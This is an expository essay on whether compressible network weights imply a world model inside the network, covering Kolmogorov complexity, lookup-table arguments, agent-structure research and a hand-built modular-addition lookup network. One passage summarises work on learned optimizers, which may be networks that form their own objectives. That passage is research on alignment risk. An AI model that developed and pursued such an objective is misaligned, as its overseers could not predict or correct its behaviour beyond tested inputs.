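# Whether short network weights imply a model inside the network

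## The claim that short weights mean a model inside

A neural network is a program made of code and weights. The code is fixed and usually short, and it passes numbers through a series of layers, multiplying and adding. The weights are a long list of numbers that the code uses as multipliers. Engineers write the code and decide how many weights there will be. Training then sets the weights' values by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring its error, and shifting each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Two networks with the same code and different weights can do entirely different things, so whatever a network has learned is in its weights.

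A network with a million weights of 16 bits each takes up 16 million bits, but it can sometimes be described in far fewer because many of the weights are zero, repeat, or tolerate heavy rounding. Some researchers who study the insides of AI systems would like to infer from a short description that a network contains a model of the world. The argument is that a network that stored its answers one by one would need room for all of them. If a network answers well without that room, it must be working the answers out, and to work out correct answers about the world it presumably needs some model of the world. This inference would be useful because the length of the description can at least be estimated from outside, while a network's inner workings are very hard to read directly. Whether the inference is valid is an open question.

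### One function, several mechanisms

If we ignore air resistance and measure distance in units of about 4.9 metres, a dropped stone falls 1, 4, 9 and 16 units in 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds, and t² units in t seconds. Here are three programs that predict the distance for any whole number of seconds up to 999.

- The table holds a thousand squares and reads off the entry for t.
- The multiplier multiplies t by itself.
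- The simulator keeps two running numbers, a position that starts at 0 and a speed that starts at 1. For each second that passes it adds the speed to the position, then adds 2 to the speed. The position runs through 1, 4, 9, 16, and the speed is the stone's average speed during that second.

All three compute the same function, meaning the complete mapping from inputs to outputs over some domain (the set of inputs under consideration, here 0 to 999). They differ in mechanism, the steps by which a program gets from input to output. *Behavior versus structure*, a page by the research group Dovetail, uses the usual mathematical definition of a function as a set of input-output pairs, which doesn't specify how the outputs are produced. Its examples are x + x and 2x, and the sorting methods quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same sorted list by different steps. Every computable function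 has infinitely many programs that compute it. Length and running time are properties of those programs, and at most we can assign the function itself the minimum of each among them.

Of the three, only the simulator contains a world model in a strict sense, meaning internal states and steps that correspond to the states and dynamics of the environment and that the program uses to produce its output. There is some dispute about how to make "correspond" precise. No number inside the multiplier stands for the stone's speed, and its single step matches nothing that happens to the stone as it falls, although the multiplier is just as accurate and a physicist would say that the formula t² sums up the physics.

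The argument from shortness aims to rule out a lookup table, which is a program that stores an answer for each input and retrieves it without computing it from the input. Alfred Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) adds a useful test for one, which is whether, for every input, one can point to a row and say which input and output it belongs to. A table with cleverly abbreviated entries is still a lookup table by this test. A program that reduces its input to the last digit and then looks up the square of that digit is not, since each row serves infinitely many inputs, and Harwood counts it as computing the function. A commenter on the post remarked that almost all real programs mix calculation with lookup. Harwood agreed that there is a spectrum, but replied that a small program covering a large domain has to capture something non-trivial about the function somewhere, whatever else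 it looks up.

The table differs from the multiplier and the simulator in size. The thousand squares up to 999² need at most 20 bits each, or 20,000 bits in all. If the domain is extended to 999,999, the table grows to 40 million bits, while the other two do not change, provided their arithmetic can handle long numbers. Even the most economical coding of the rows only slows this growth.

### What length measures

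The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to specify it in an agreed code. With a code made for the occasion, the complete works of Shakespeare have a one-bit description, because the decompressor (the program that rebuilds the object from its short description) can contain the plays. The count therefore has to include the length of the decompressor.

Kolmogorov complexity does this in the most general way available. Fix a universal computer U, one that can run any program. Then

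K(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program p such that U(p) = x.

A million repetitions of "01" have a tiny K, since a one-line loop prints them. A million digits from a fair coin almost certainly have a K close to a million, because no program much shorter than the list itself will print them.

The choice of U makes a limited difference. For any other computer V, an interpreter that runs V's programs on U can be written in some number of bits, c, and put in front of any of those programs. So K measured on U exceeds K measured on V by at most c, and c does not depend on x. This is the additive constant that accompanies every statement about K. It is negligible for an object of many gigabytes, but it may not be for the thousand squares. If two reasonable languages differ by a few thousand bits, the length of the shortest program for a 20,000-bit table is not very sharply defined. Small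 trained networks, which researchers can take apart most thoroughly, fall into this size range.

K also has the drawback that no program can compute it. Suppose a k-bit program could. We could then build a second program around it that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose K is at least n. This second program needs k bits, plus a fixed amount of extra code, plus the few bits it takes to write down n. For large n, the total is well below n, so the program prints a string that no program that short can print. This contradiction means the k-bit program can't exist. We can still find upper bounds, since K(x) is at most the length of a compressed version of x plus the length of the decompressor, but failing to compress x proves nothing. This is less of a handicap for the claim about networks than it sounds, since the claim only requires that a short description exist.

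The same idea applies to functions: K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. Write w for a network's weights and f for its function. Since the weights and the fixed code together are one program for f,

K(f) ≤ K(w) + c ≤ |w| + c′,

where |w| is the plain size of the weights in bits and the constants cover the fixed code and the choice of computer. Short weights put a ceiling on the complexity of the function. The inequality does not run the other way, because a bloated network can compute a very simple function.

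### Altair's length filter

The clearest published version of the argument comes from a debate about agents. In August 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked on the forum LessWrong whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, and the forum's *Agent-Structure Problem* page lists later posts on the question. Safety is a large part of the motive, because good behaviour on tested inputs is weak evidence of how a system will behave on others, while its mechanism determines what it will do on all of them.

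John Wentworth (2022) stated the question more precisely in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. He hoped for a theorem that a system which robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of states very probably has an internal world model and a search process. The theorem must be about the system's structure, so a proof that the system only behaves as if it had a model would not count. The probability may approach 1 as models grow, which Wentworth said he allowed mainly so that compression arguments could be used.

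Alex Altair, of Dovetail, spelled out the compression argument in April 2024 in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. In his setting, the environment emits an observation, the policy (the rule that chooses actions) updates its memory and returns an action, and the environment changes in response. For simplicity, each observation and each action is a single bit. Altair runs every policy π in a class of environments for t rounds, gives it a score perf(π, t), and discards the policies that score below some level r.

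Lookup tables survive this first cut. A table whose key is the sequence of observations so far, and whose entry is the next action, can imitate any policy whatever, including the best one. But it needs a row for every possible sequence, and the number of sequences doubles with each round. Forty rounds already take more than a trillion rows. Altair therefore adds a cap, n, on the length of the policy:

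POL(t, r, n) = {π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n}.

If a good table's behaviour can survive compression, the compressed policy may fit under the cap. In that case, he writes, "the structure of the compression becomes the structure of the shorter policy", and his argument depends mostly on this claim.

What he hopes to prove is a limit. Let struct(π) measure how agent-like a policy is on the inside, with 0 for a lookup table and 1 for an ideal agent, where an agent has a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values. Let δ be the gap between a policy's performance and the ideal; it replaces r, because after t rounds only finitely many scores are possible, and a bar that kept rising would end up excluding everybody. Altair wants a function ε(t, δ, n) such that every policy that passes the filter satisfies

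struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n),

and such that, for each fixed n, ε goes to 0 as the runs get longer and the performance gets closer to ideal. (His formula sends δ to infinity together with t, which cannot be right for a gap; the sense is plainly that the gap closes.) The cap must also leave room for at least one real agent, or the filter would return nothing of interest.

Altair allows that there may be a whole family of policies that reach perfect performance in the limit with no agent structure, and that even if there is not, the limit may hold in one variable at a time but fail jointly. He declines to call the statement a conjecture, because a conjecture must be true or false and he has specified only the input and output types of most of his objects, especially struct. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* page calls it a "pre-formal conjecture".

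### Search as a compressed policy

Five years earlier, Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues had reasoned similarly about search in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They worried that training might produce a network that is itself an optimizer, with its own objective. They define an optimizer by its mechanism. Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system counts as one if it internally searches through possible plans or actions according to some objective.

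One reason they give for why training would produce such a thing is compression. Some tasks need a very complicated policy, and training generally favours simple solutions. Some training procedures penalise large weights, the architecture tends to favour simple functions, and a network of limited size has to use its capacity efficiently. Under that pressure, a policy that uses general features of the task has an advantage over one that memorises outputs. Search is an extreme case, because the weights need to hold only a method for finding good actions, not the actions themselves. Chess, Go and shogi have enormous numbers of positions, yet one strategy, tree search guided by rules of thumb, plays well in all of them. By contrast, a classifier trained on random noise has no pattern to compress.

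Their example is a network trained to find a path through a single maze. The maze is so long that a list of its turns would be longer than a general maze-solving algorithm. If training selects for short programs, it might find the general solver, which would work on every maze even though training included only one.

Altair's post also has a maze example, which gives a reason to doubt the claim. In mazes without loops, "stay against the left wall" always leads to the exit. He uses this to show that the class of environments must be diverse, or a policy of no interest will do well. Compared with the example in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, it also shows that a policy can be much shorter than a list of turns without searching or keeping a map.

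Hubinger and colleagues hedge their claim. They think search is a plausible result if training really looks for the shortest program, but a much less certain one for realistic training, which changes weights by small local steps and may never reach a good search algorithm surrounded by poor ones. Deep learning also lacks one source of pressure towards compression that evolution has, because it selects on the weights directly, whereas evolution selects on DNA, a far smaller object from which a brain must grow. Hubinger and colleagues also guess that a penalty on running time would work against search. Most of these doubts concern whether training yields short descriptions at all. Even if it does, inferring a world model from them takes three more steps.

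### The inference in three steps

Both arguments rely on regularity, which is any pattern in data that lets one describe the data in fewer bits than listing it in full would take. In these terms, the inference is as follows.

1. Short weights imply a regular function.
2. A network whose function is regular computes the function by using the regularity.
3. The regularity that the network uses is the regularity of the environment.

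Short weights imply a regular function almost by definition, because of the inequality between K(f) and K(w). But "short" here means short relative to a listing of the function over its domain, not relative to the weights before compression. Suppose a network for the falling stone has 16 million bits of weights and somebody compresses them to one million. That is a sixteenfold saving, but one million bits could still store the table of a thousand squares fifty times.

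Altair's half-sentence goes from a regular function to a mechanism that uses the regularity. A pattern in the answers guarantees that some short program produces them, but not that the network works like that program. The thousand squares have a very short description ("the squares of 0 to 999"), but a network can still produce them by looking them up in a table.

Even if the network exploits a pattern, it may not contain a world model. The multiplier and the wall-follower both exploit patterns, but neither has internal states that track the stone or the maze. To show that the network has a world model, one also has to show that the pattern it uses belongs to the environment's own states and dynamics, and is more than a convenient fact about the answers. Showing that the network carries information about its environment is not enough. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic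 analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, measure how much an optimal policy reveals about the environment it is optimal for, and they state that their result makes no claim about the form of any internal model. Their measure depends only on the policy, so it gives the same value for a lookup table and a planner that choose the same actions.

Alex Flint raised a further difficulty in a comment on Wentworth's post. He replaced an agent that first builds a model of the world and then plans with it with a program that starts from an arbitrary plan and improves it step by step. At each step, the program draws a few candidate world models at random, scores each against the evidence, and adjusts the plan a little for each candidate in proportion to its score. In the long run this program should arrive at the same plan, usually with more computation, but its memory never holds a best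 guess about the world. It makes heavy use of regularities in the environment, yet someone who read its machine code would have trouble saying which part was the model. Flint thought it would be very interesting to show that the most computationally efficient version has to keep modelling and planning separate.

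## What a limit on length rules out

The argument from shortness starts by ruling out lookup tables. A cap on a program's length excludes some of them, but which ones depends on what counts as a table and how many inputs the answers cover.

### A machine that converses by table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation without thinking. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. That view is one way to read the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. English has a finite number of words, and a person can type only so many sentences in an hour, so there are finitely many conversations of an hour or less. A large, well-funded team could in principle list all those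 in which one party's remarks make sense. The machine keeps this list on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine picks at random a conversation on the list that begins with that sentence, and types its second line. After the judge's next sentence, the machine picks from the conversations that begin with the three lines so far, and so on.

Block argues that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers who wrote them. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

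The table would be enormous, an objection Block takes up himself. He estimates that there are 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words and supposes, in what he admits is an arbitrary guess, that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's test might take a hundred sentences, which gives 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block doesn't think this defeats his argument, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, and a counterexample to such a claim only has to be logically possible.

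In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out what physics would allow a real memorizing machine to do, based on how much information space and time can hold and transmit. He summarized his result in a 2015 blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, saying that such a machine could pass a test of no more than a few seconds.

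A similar calculation applies to language models, which predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) of a text. The blogger julianrdcosta, in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* (2026), works it out for Pythia-12b, a fairly small model with a vocabulary of 50,688 tokens and room for 2,048 tokens of input. Its weights take up about 40 gigabytes, while a table with an output for every possible input would take about 10^9641 bytes. The post replies to Erik Hoel's *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), which argues about theories of consciousness by substituting other programs, including lookup tables, for language models. Hoel answered in a comment under the post that nobody needs to be able to build the substitute, since a theory can fail on a hypothetical machine. That may be right for his purpose, but someone who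 wants to know what is in the 40 gigabytes of weights can still rule out that table.

Many people have taken the table's size to be the answer to Block as well. They argue that the only way to explain a compact, fast program that converses is to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and has some ability to learn and reason. On this view, a table differs from a mind in how its size and running time grow with the length of the conversation, and the table's size grows exponentially. This argument closely resembles the one from short weights to a world model, and it has the same gap. The table's size shows only that a compact program is not the table, which leaves a great many other programs. Nor has anybody proved how small or simple a conversing program can be. Proofs of the minimum resources a task requires are among the hardest in computer science.

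Block had considered a version of this answer. The AI researchers Newell and Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search, so one might define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without such an explosion. Block objected first that this is a condition on internal processing, so anyone who adds it has conceded his main point. He also thought the definition would count other odd machines as intelligent. One computes the paths of all the elementary particles in your body, under Newtonian physics, and reads off what your fingers would do at the keyboard. It solves the same equations repeatedly, whether for an hour or a year, so its computation need not grow exponentially. Block thinks it is arguably not intelligent, because it only computes trajectories. It contains a very detailed model of you, but whether it also contains a model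 of the thing you are talking about depends on what is in your head.

### Harwood's bound

If we fix the number of answers, we can say how low a cap on length must be to exclude lookup tables. Harwood did this in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* for a program that stores representations of each input and output in a list, then searches the list for the input it receives. The list has m cells, half for inputs and half for outputs. Spelling out long strings would waste space, so he lets the program give each distinct string a short codeword and use a separate routine to translate between codewords and strings.

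Suppose there are N distinct entries, the i-th occurs n_i times, and its codeword has l_i bits. The n_i add up to m, and the table takes up

L = n_1 l_1 + n_2 l_2 + … + n_N l_N

bits. The codewords cannot all be short. The table is one long run of bits, and the program must be able to tell where each codeword ends. Codes that allow this obey the Kraft–McMillan inequality:

2^(−l_1) + 2^(−l_2) + … + 2^(−l_N) ≤ 1.

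We can think of it as a budget. A one-bit codeword uses up half of it, a two-bit codeword a quarter, and a ten-bit codeword about a thousandth. If some of the budget were left over we could shorten a codeword, so the shortest possible table spends all of it (provided we let lengths be fractions). The remaining question is how to divide the budget between common and rare entries. Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for minimising something under a constraint, give the condition

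n_i = λ ln 2 · 2^(−l_i)

for every i, with the same constant λ throughout. Now add up both sides over all i. The left side gives m and the powers of two on the right add up to 1, so m = λ ln 2. Hence 2^(−l_i) = n_i/m, which means that l_i = log2(m/n_i), and the shortest table has length

L_min = Σ n_i log2(m/n_i).

An entry that fills a quarter of the cells gets a two-bit codeword, and one that occurs once in 1,024 cells gets ten bits. Real codewords have whole numbers of bits, and the program also needs code to search the table and translate the entries. Both requirements can only make the program longer.

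Harwood's example is a black box that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. The program inside is 1,000,000 bits long. If the tester avoids inputs that already end in a thousand zeros, no string appears twice among the inputs and outputs. Every n_i is then 1 and the table needs at least m log2 m bits, which reaches 1,000,000 when m is about 63,000. So after about 31,500 correct answers, a table would be too long to fit in the box. This holds whether the test strings are ten thousand bits long or a billion. Repeated outputs take fewer bits to store, so a tester who wants to rule out a table with fewer tests should pick inputs whose outputs differ.

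As Harwood points out, the box might still contain a different function that agrees with the expected one on all the inputs tested.

Commenters on the post asked what else might be in the box. One described a program that can check a proposed answer but has no method for finding one, so it tries every candidate in turn. Harwood objected that a program must already have calculated f(x) to check an answer against it. But the commenter had in mind something like an equation that one can't solve for x, and seems to be right about that case. We can check that 7 solves x³ + x = 350 by substituting it. Such a program is not a table, and it can be short.

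Another commenter held that, for most practical purposes, calculating a function is just a very good way of compressing its lookup table, and asked why the difference matters. Harwood replied that a person or a language model can meet more possible inputs than it could ever store, so a program that looks up its answers will at some point behave differently from one that calculates them. The commenter answered that "table or algorithm" is almost never as important as "which algorithm", and Harwood thought this was fair. That concession is awkward for anyone hoping to find a world model, because a world model is one particular algorithm.

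A third commenter asked about a program that divides the input by the number of rows in a table and uses the remainder as the row number, perhaps after applying a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number. Every input then gets some entry from the table. Harwood replied that he had tacitly assumed inputs from outside the table would produce an error, or at least a wrong answer. He also agreed that, to rule out the use of a table anywhere in the program, one should look at the number of distinct outputs. A function with yes/no answers has only two, so the test rules out almost nothing.

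### Tables that do not store their inputs

Harwood's result holds only for tables that store their inputs, though he calls it a hard bound. Suppose a table stores 1,024 inputs, numbered from 0 to 1,023, each with a yes/no answer, and half the answers are yes. The table has 2,048 cells. Each input occurs once and takes log2(2,048) = 11 bits. Each of the two answers fills 512 cells, so it takes log2(2,048/512) = 2 bits per cell. A row therefore takes 13 bits and the whole table 13,312.

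The obvious way to store these answers, however, is as a string of 1,024 bits, with the answer to input k at position k. The inputs take up no room because their positions identify them. This is still a lookup table by Harwood's test, since every bit belongs to one input. julianrdcosta's post has a similar example in hardware, a memory chip for the single-digit times table. The chip uses the two digits as an address, so the cell at (7, 8) holds 56 and no cell holds the pair 7, 8. With long outputs the saving is smaller. For the thousand squares of the falling stone, the formula gives about 21,900 bits, while a plain array of 20-bit cells takes 20,000.

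Position can only do this job if the inputs form a neat sequence. But even if they are arbitrary strings, such as people's names, the table doesn't have to store them. Computer scientists call the task of storing answers for arbitrary keys the retrieval problem. *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership* (Dietzfelbinger and Pagh, 2008) defines it as returning specified values for a given set of n keys, while allowing any answer at all for other keys. That freedom saves space. A dictionary has to recognise that a key is missing, so it must store something about its keys. *Fast Succinct Retrieval and Approximate Membership using Ribbon* (2021) remarks that retrieval structures, "surprisingly", need not.

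*What if we tried Less Power?* (2023) illustrates the problem using a structure that returns 0 for John, 1 for Mary, and so on through a list of typical English names.

1. Make an array with half as many cells as there are names, and let a hash function send each name to a cell. On average each cell gets two names.
2. If all the names in a cell have the same answer, write that answer in the cell.
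3. If they disagree, write a conflict marker instead, and put those names through the same procedure again with a smaller array and a new hash function. Repeat until no conflicts remain.

A lookup hashes the name and reads its cell, then moves to the next array if the cell holds a conflict marker. If half the answers are 0 and half are 1, a name shares its cell with one name of the opposite answer on average, and the chance that it shares with no such name is 1/e, or about 37%. Each array is therefore about 63% as large as the one before, and together they have e/2 ≈ 1.36 cells per name. A cell has three possible contents and takes two bits, so the structure needs about 2.72 bits per name. For 1,024 names that is roughly 2,800 bits, plus a little code for the hashing, however long the names are.

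Better structures spread each answer over several cells and come close to one bit per name. In general, storing arbitrary v-bit answers for n names takes at least nv bits. Dietzfelbinger and Pagh get within a factor of 1 + e^(−k) of this minimum if a lookup may take time proportional to k. *Static Retrieval Revisited* (2025) proves that some excess is unavoidable for a given lookup time, though its lower bound on the excess shrinks exponentially as lookup time grows.

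By the test of pointing to rows, a retrieval structure isn't a lookup table, because several names share a cell and no part of the array belongs to Mary alone. Yet it contains only stored answers, and it would store nonsense just as well. This is a difficulty for Harwood's claim that a small program covering a large domain must have captured something about the function. By his formula, a table for the 1,024 names needs 13,312 bits, while a retrieval structure needs about 2,800 and has captured nothing about names.

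### The bound without a definition of a table

Below nv bits these tricks stop working, and we can show why without deciding what a table is. Let X be a list of inputs and Y the list of correct answers. Write K(Y | X) for the length of the shortest program that prints Y when we give it X. Now take any program p that answers every input in X correctly. A few extra lines of code that run p on each item of X and print the results turn it into a program that prints Y from X. So

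K(Y | X) ≤ |p| + c,

where |p| is the length of p and c is the length of the extra lines, which doesn't depend on p, X or Y.

There are 2^n possible lists of n yes/no answers, but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits. With X fixed, each program prints at most one list, so fewer than one list in 2^k has a program more than k bits shorter than the list. Suppose a program gets 1,024 yes/no answers right and is shorter than 900 bits, including c. Fewer than one in 2^124 lists of that length has a program that short, so chance is not a serious explanation and the answers must have some regularity. This holds even if somebody wrote the program after seeing the answers, because the count covers every program.

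For a network, the compressed weights and the fixed code take the place of p, and the number of answers matters. Pythia-12b's 40 gigabytes are about 3.2 × 10^11 bits. Picking one token out of 50,688 takes 15.6 bits, so weights of that size have room for some 20 billion arbitrary answers. If such a network is tested on a billion inputs, the size of its weights therefore can't rule out that it stores the answers. Compression reduces the room in proportion, so weights compressed tenfold could hold only 2 billion answers. Over all possible inputs, the function has to be regular, since there are vastly more inputs than bits.

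The inequality excludes programs that store the answers uncompressed, but not programs that store them in compressed form, which can be very short if the answers have a pattern. For the box that adds a thousand zeros, K(Y | X) is tiny because one line of code produces all the outputs. Practically any program that could be in the box then satisfies the inequality.

In his argument about consciousness, Hoel uses the fact that the shortest program for a function depends only on the function. A theory that bases its predictions on the shortest program can therefore make them without any knowledge of the program that is actually running, which Hoel takes as an objection to such theories. The same objection applies to mechanisms, because K(Y | X) depends only on the questions and answers. It is the same whether the program that gave the answers has a model, a formula or a compressed list.

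### Policies in a growing environment

We can also set length aside and let the domain grow without limit, so that no finite table can cover it. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, by Winter Cross, a mathematician who works with Dovetail, gives a result of this type. Its policies are finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states, reads its input one symbol at a time, and moves between states by fixed rules. Here each state also has an action, and the policy takes the action of the state in which it stops. The input encodes the goal, the starting state of the environment and everything that has happened since.

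The environments form an infinite sequence. Each is finite, contains all the states and transitions of the one before, and comes with a finite set of goals. A policy's performance in one environment is the sum of its chances of success over all combinations of a goal and a starting state. Since a big enough table can do well in any single environment, Cross calls a policy more robust if its performance grows faster along the sequence.

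A lookup-table policy, in this setting, lists actions for finitely many inputs and takes one default action on all others. Only finitely many combinations of goal and starting state can appear in the list, so they add at most a constant to the policy's performance. On every other combination, the policy takes the default action at every step, so it can beat a policy that always takes that action by at most a constant, however large the environment gets.

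A policy that is more robust than every one-action policy can't be a table, so it must send infinitely many inputs to each of at least two actions. Otherwise we could list the exceptions and make the remaining action the default. A machine with finitely many states can handle infinitely many inputs only by going round a loop of states, so each of the two actions has a loop that leads to it. Cross counts these as two distinct loops, which seems slightly too strong, because an automaton with two states that switches state at every symbol can take one action for inputs of even length and another for inputs of odd length with only one loop.

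The result does support a modest inference from behaviour to mechanism. But a policy that looks only at the last symbol of its input also has loops, as does the table that uses a remainder as its row number, and Cross says that loops are only vague evidence of agent structure. In some environments a single default action may do so well that hardly any policy would meet the standard. According to Cross, similar results hold for other sequences of environments and for automata with a simple form of extra memory, and the obvious next step is to extend the proof to Turing machines, which can run any program. Because robustness concerns unlimited growth, though, the result doesn't give a tester of a real network a figure like Harwood's 31,500 answers.

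Length matters again if we ask how it changes as the environment grows. Suppose a program is given data on the environment, such as the plan of a maze, and must turn it into a policy. If the policy has an unrelated action for each possible observation, the program needs roughly one bit per observation even with only two actions to choose from, so its length doubles when the number of observations doubles. A program that reads the plan and searches for a route to the exit has the same length for every maze. Likewise, a program that searches through the possible moves of a game can stay the same length when the board gets larger. Both search programs contain only a procedure and a short statement of the goal, without a list of actions.

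A plain table cannot keep a fixed length in this way, but some very simple policies can. A policy that always turns left has a fixed length, shorter than that of any search program, and it is hard to say what its goal would be. The wall-follower also has a fixed length, and it never looks at the plan.

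## Lookup tables that compress because their data are regular

A limit on description length still allows some lookup tables, because a complete table has a very short description when its answers follow a simple rule.

To see why, take a program that computes f and put a loop around it that goes through the domain and prints each answer. The result is a program that prints the whole table, so

K(table) ≤ K(f) + K(domain) + c,

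where K(domain) is the cost of stating which inputs to go through and c covers the loop. For the inputs 0 to n − 1, stating the domain takes little more than the log2 n bits needed to write down n. One line of code prints the thousand squares of the falling stone, and for a million squares the line grows by three digits.

Conversely, given a program that prints the table, a few extra lines will pick out the entry for any input. On a fixed finite domain, the shortest description of a table and the shortest description of its function therefore differ by very little. *Truth Table Minimization of Computational Models* (2013), a thesis in complexity theory, relies on the same correspondence when it treats a string of bits as the list of a function's yes/no answers and examines how simple a device could compute them.

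### The perfect chess table

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) described two impractical ways for a machine to play perfect chess. The machine could follow every line of play from the current position to the end of the game, then work backward to find which moves win, draw or lose. Or it could use a "dictionary" of all possible positions, roughly 10^43 of them, with the correct move for each.

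The first method can produce the dictionary. A program that goes through the positions, works backward from the end of the game for each one and prints the best move needs only the rules of chess and some search code. The rules take little space, since *Toledo Nanochess* (Toledo, 2010) fits a chess program that handles all the legal moves into 1,257 non-blank characters, or about 10,000 bits. A dictionary of 10^43 entries can therefore be described in perhaps a few tens of thousands of bits, although nobody could ever run the program that prints it.

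Chess endgame tables, which give the result of every position with only a few pieces left, are one example. In *Reducing tablebase size with search*, a discussion on the forum TalkChess, a programmer who posts as "syzygy" remarked that one can distribute the tables for any number of pieces by distributing the program that generates them, and that chess contains no more information than its rules.

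A commenter under the post *An Analogy for Interpretability* added a qualification. Many positions have several equally good moves, and the dictionary has to list one. The dictionary keeps its short description if the generator always takes the alphabetically first move, but if it picks at random, any description must also include the random choices. Each choice between two equally good moves takes one bit to record, so if only one position in a thousand had such a tie, the choices would add about 10^40 bits. A machine would use both dictionaries in the same way and play equally well with either, but the description of the random one would be too long to write down. A table of results doesn't have this problem, because every position has exactly one correct result.

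The post is about a tiny program that solves chess by searching the whole game. Its author suggests that the giant table the program amounts to is really what beats every opponent, and that nobody could interpret that table without holding all of it in mind. When the commenter guessed that interpretability must be related to low Kolmogorov complexity, the author answered that low complexity doesn't guarantee interpretability.

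### A network that looks up its sums

It is easy to build a neural network counterpart to the chess table, for example one for addition modulo 113. This operation adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs.

The network takes 226 input numbers. The first 113 are all 0 except for a 1 at the position of the first number, x, and the other 113 encode the second number, y, in the same way. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) uses this input format. The next layer has 12,769 hidden units, one for each pair (i, j) of possible values of x and y. Unit (i, j) adds the input for x = i to the input for y = j, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with 0. It therefore outputs 1 if x = i and y = j, and 0 otherwise, so exactly one unit outputs 1 for each input pair. The last layer has 113 outputs, one for each possible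 answer. Unit (i, j) has a connection of weight 1 to the output for the sum of i and j, and of weight 0 to the others.

The weights number

- 12,769 × 226 = 2,885,794 from inputs to hidden units,
- 12,769 for the subtractions, and
- 12,769 × 113 = 1,442,897 from hidden units to outputs,

which makes 4,341,460. At 16 bits each they take up about 69 million bits. The bare table needs far less room. One answer out of 113 takes log2 113 ≈ 6.82 bits, so 12,769 answers take about 87,000 bits.

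This Python program generates all the weights:

```
from numpy import *
p = 113
W = zeros((p*p, 2*p))
V = zeros((p, p*p))
B = -ones(p*p)
for i in range(p):
    for j in range(p):
        k = p*i + j
        W[k, i] = W[k, p+j] = 1
        V[(i+j) % p, k] = 1
```

The program has about 200 characters, or 1,700 bits, which is a fiftieth of the size of the bare table. Even if a different programming language added a few thousand bits, the program would still be much too short to hold 87,000 bits of arbitrary answers. The answers must therefore be regular, as the argument from shortness implies, but the next step of the argument, that the network uses this regularity, is false. The network never adds i and j modulo 113. It finds the unit for the pair and reads off the answer that unit points to.

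We can check this by redirecting the connection of unit (5, 9) from output 14 to output 15. The network then gets 5 + 9 wrong and every other sum right. If we instead replaced all the answers with random ones, the mechanism would stay the same, with the same units, number of weights and steps from input to output. But for nearly all such replacements, the shortest description of the weights would be at least about 87,000 bits, roughly fifty times as long as for the original network.

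The order of the hidden units has a similar effect to the ties in chess. The program puts the units in a neat order, but any order gives the same outputs. There are 12,769! orders, and specifying a randomly chosen one takes about 156,000 bits, more than the table itself. To describe a shuffled network briefly, someone has to notice that the order doesn't matter and describe a sorted version instead.

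The table can also be built into other network designs. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) considers a network whose hidden units multiply a weighted sum over the first number's inputs by a weighted sum over the second's. The paper writes the target for output l as the sum over s of x_s · y_(l−s), where x_s is 1 if the first number is s, and y_(l−s) is 1 if the second is l − s modulo p. Each product stands for one row of the table, so a network with one hidden unit per product would be the table written out. But far fewer units are enough. For odd p, *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) builds a network from periodic functions with at most 4p hidden units, or 452 for p = 113. The weights of the table network and the periodic network both follow from formulas, so a short description of the weights doesn't tell us which of the two we have.

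This counterexample does not directly affect Altair's filter, which caps the length of the uncompressed policy. At 69 million bits, the table network would fail any reasonable cap. The counterexample does apply if the network is compressed first. Altair expects the structure of the compression to reappear in the shorter policy, and here it does, since the ten lines contain the expression (i+j) % p. But the shorter policy is a different program from the network, so someone who compresses a network to find out how it works may end up with an explanation that is correct only for the compressed version.

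### Who uses the regularity

Only the person who writes the short description of the table network uses the regularity in its data, while the network itself just looks up entries. Similarly, a machine that plays from the printed chess dictionary looks up its moves, whether they came from a search or, as Shannon allowed, from a chess master.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott would object to drawing the line there. His *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013) replies to Block's conversing machine by showing how to turn an intelligent program into such a table by mechanical steps. The program models a person he calls Aunt Bertha. For an hour, it repeatedly reads the judge's line, updates a store of beliefs, and replies. The conversion adds a separate branch for each line the judge could type. The input within a branch is fixed, so one can run the code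 for the reply in advance and keep only the text it would print. Repeating this for each later line until the hour is up produces a gigantic list of if-statements equivalent to Block's table. Software that optimises programs routinely makes changes of this kind on a smaller scale. McDermott argues that the behaviour never changes and that no single step could plausibly remove the intelligence, so the table has whatever mental states the original program had.

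The same steps turn the expression (x + y) % 113 into 12,769 branches that each return a constant. McDermott may be right about mental states, but whether a program has a world model depends on what happens inside it while it runs, and these steps change that. At the start, Aunt Bertha's program stores one belief about the judge's name and uses it in every reply that mentions the name. By the end, as McDermott points out, the store of beliefs is no longer needed, and the name appears separately in a huge number of prepared replies. The first and last programs work differently, even though the change between them is gradual.

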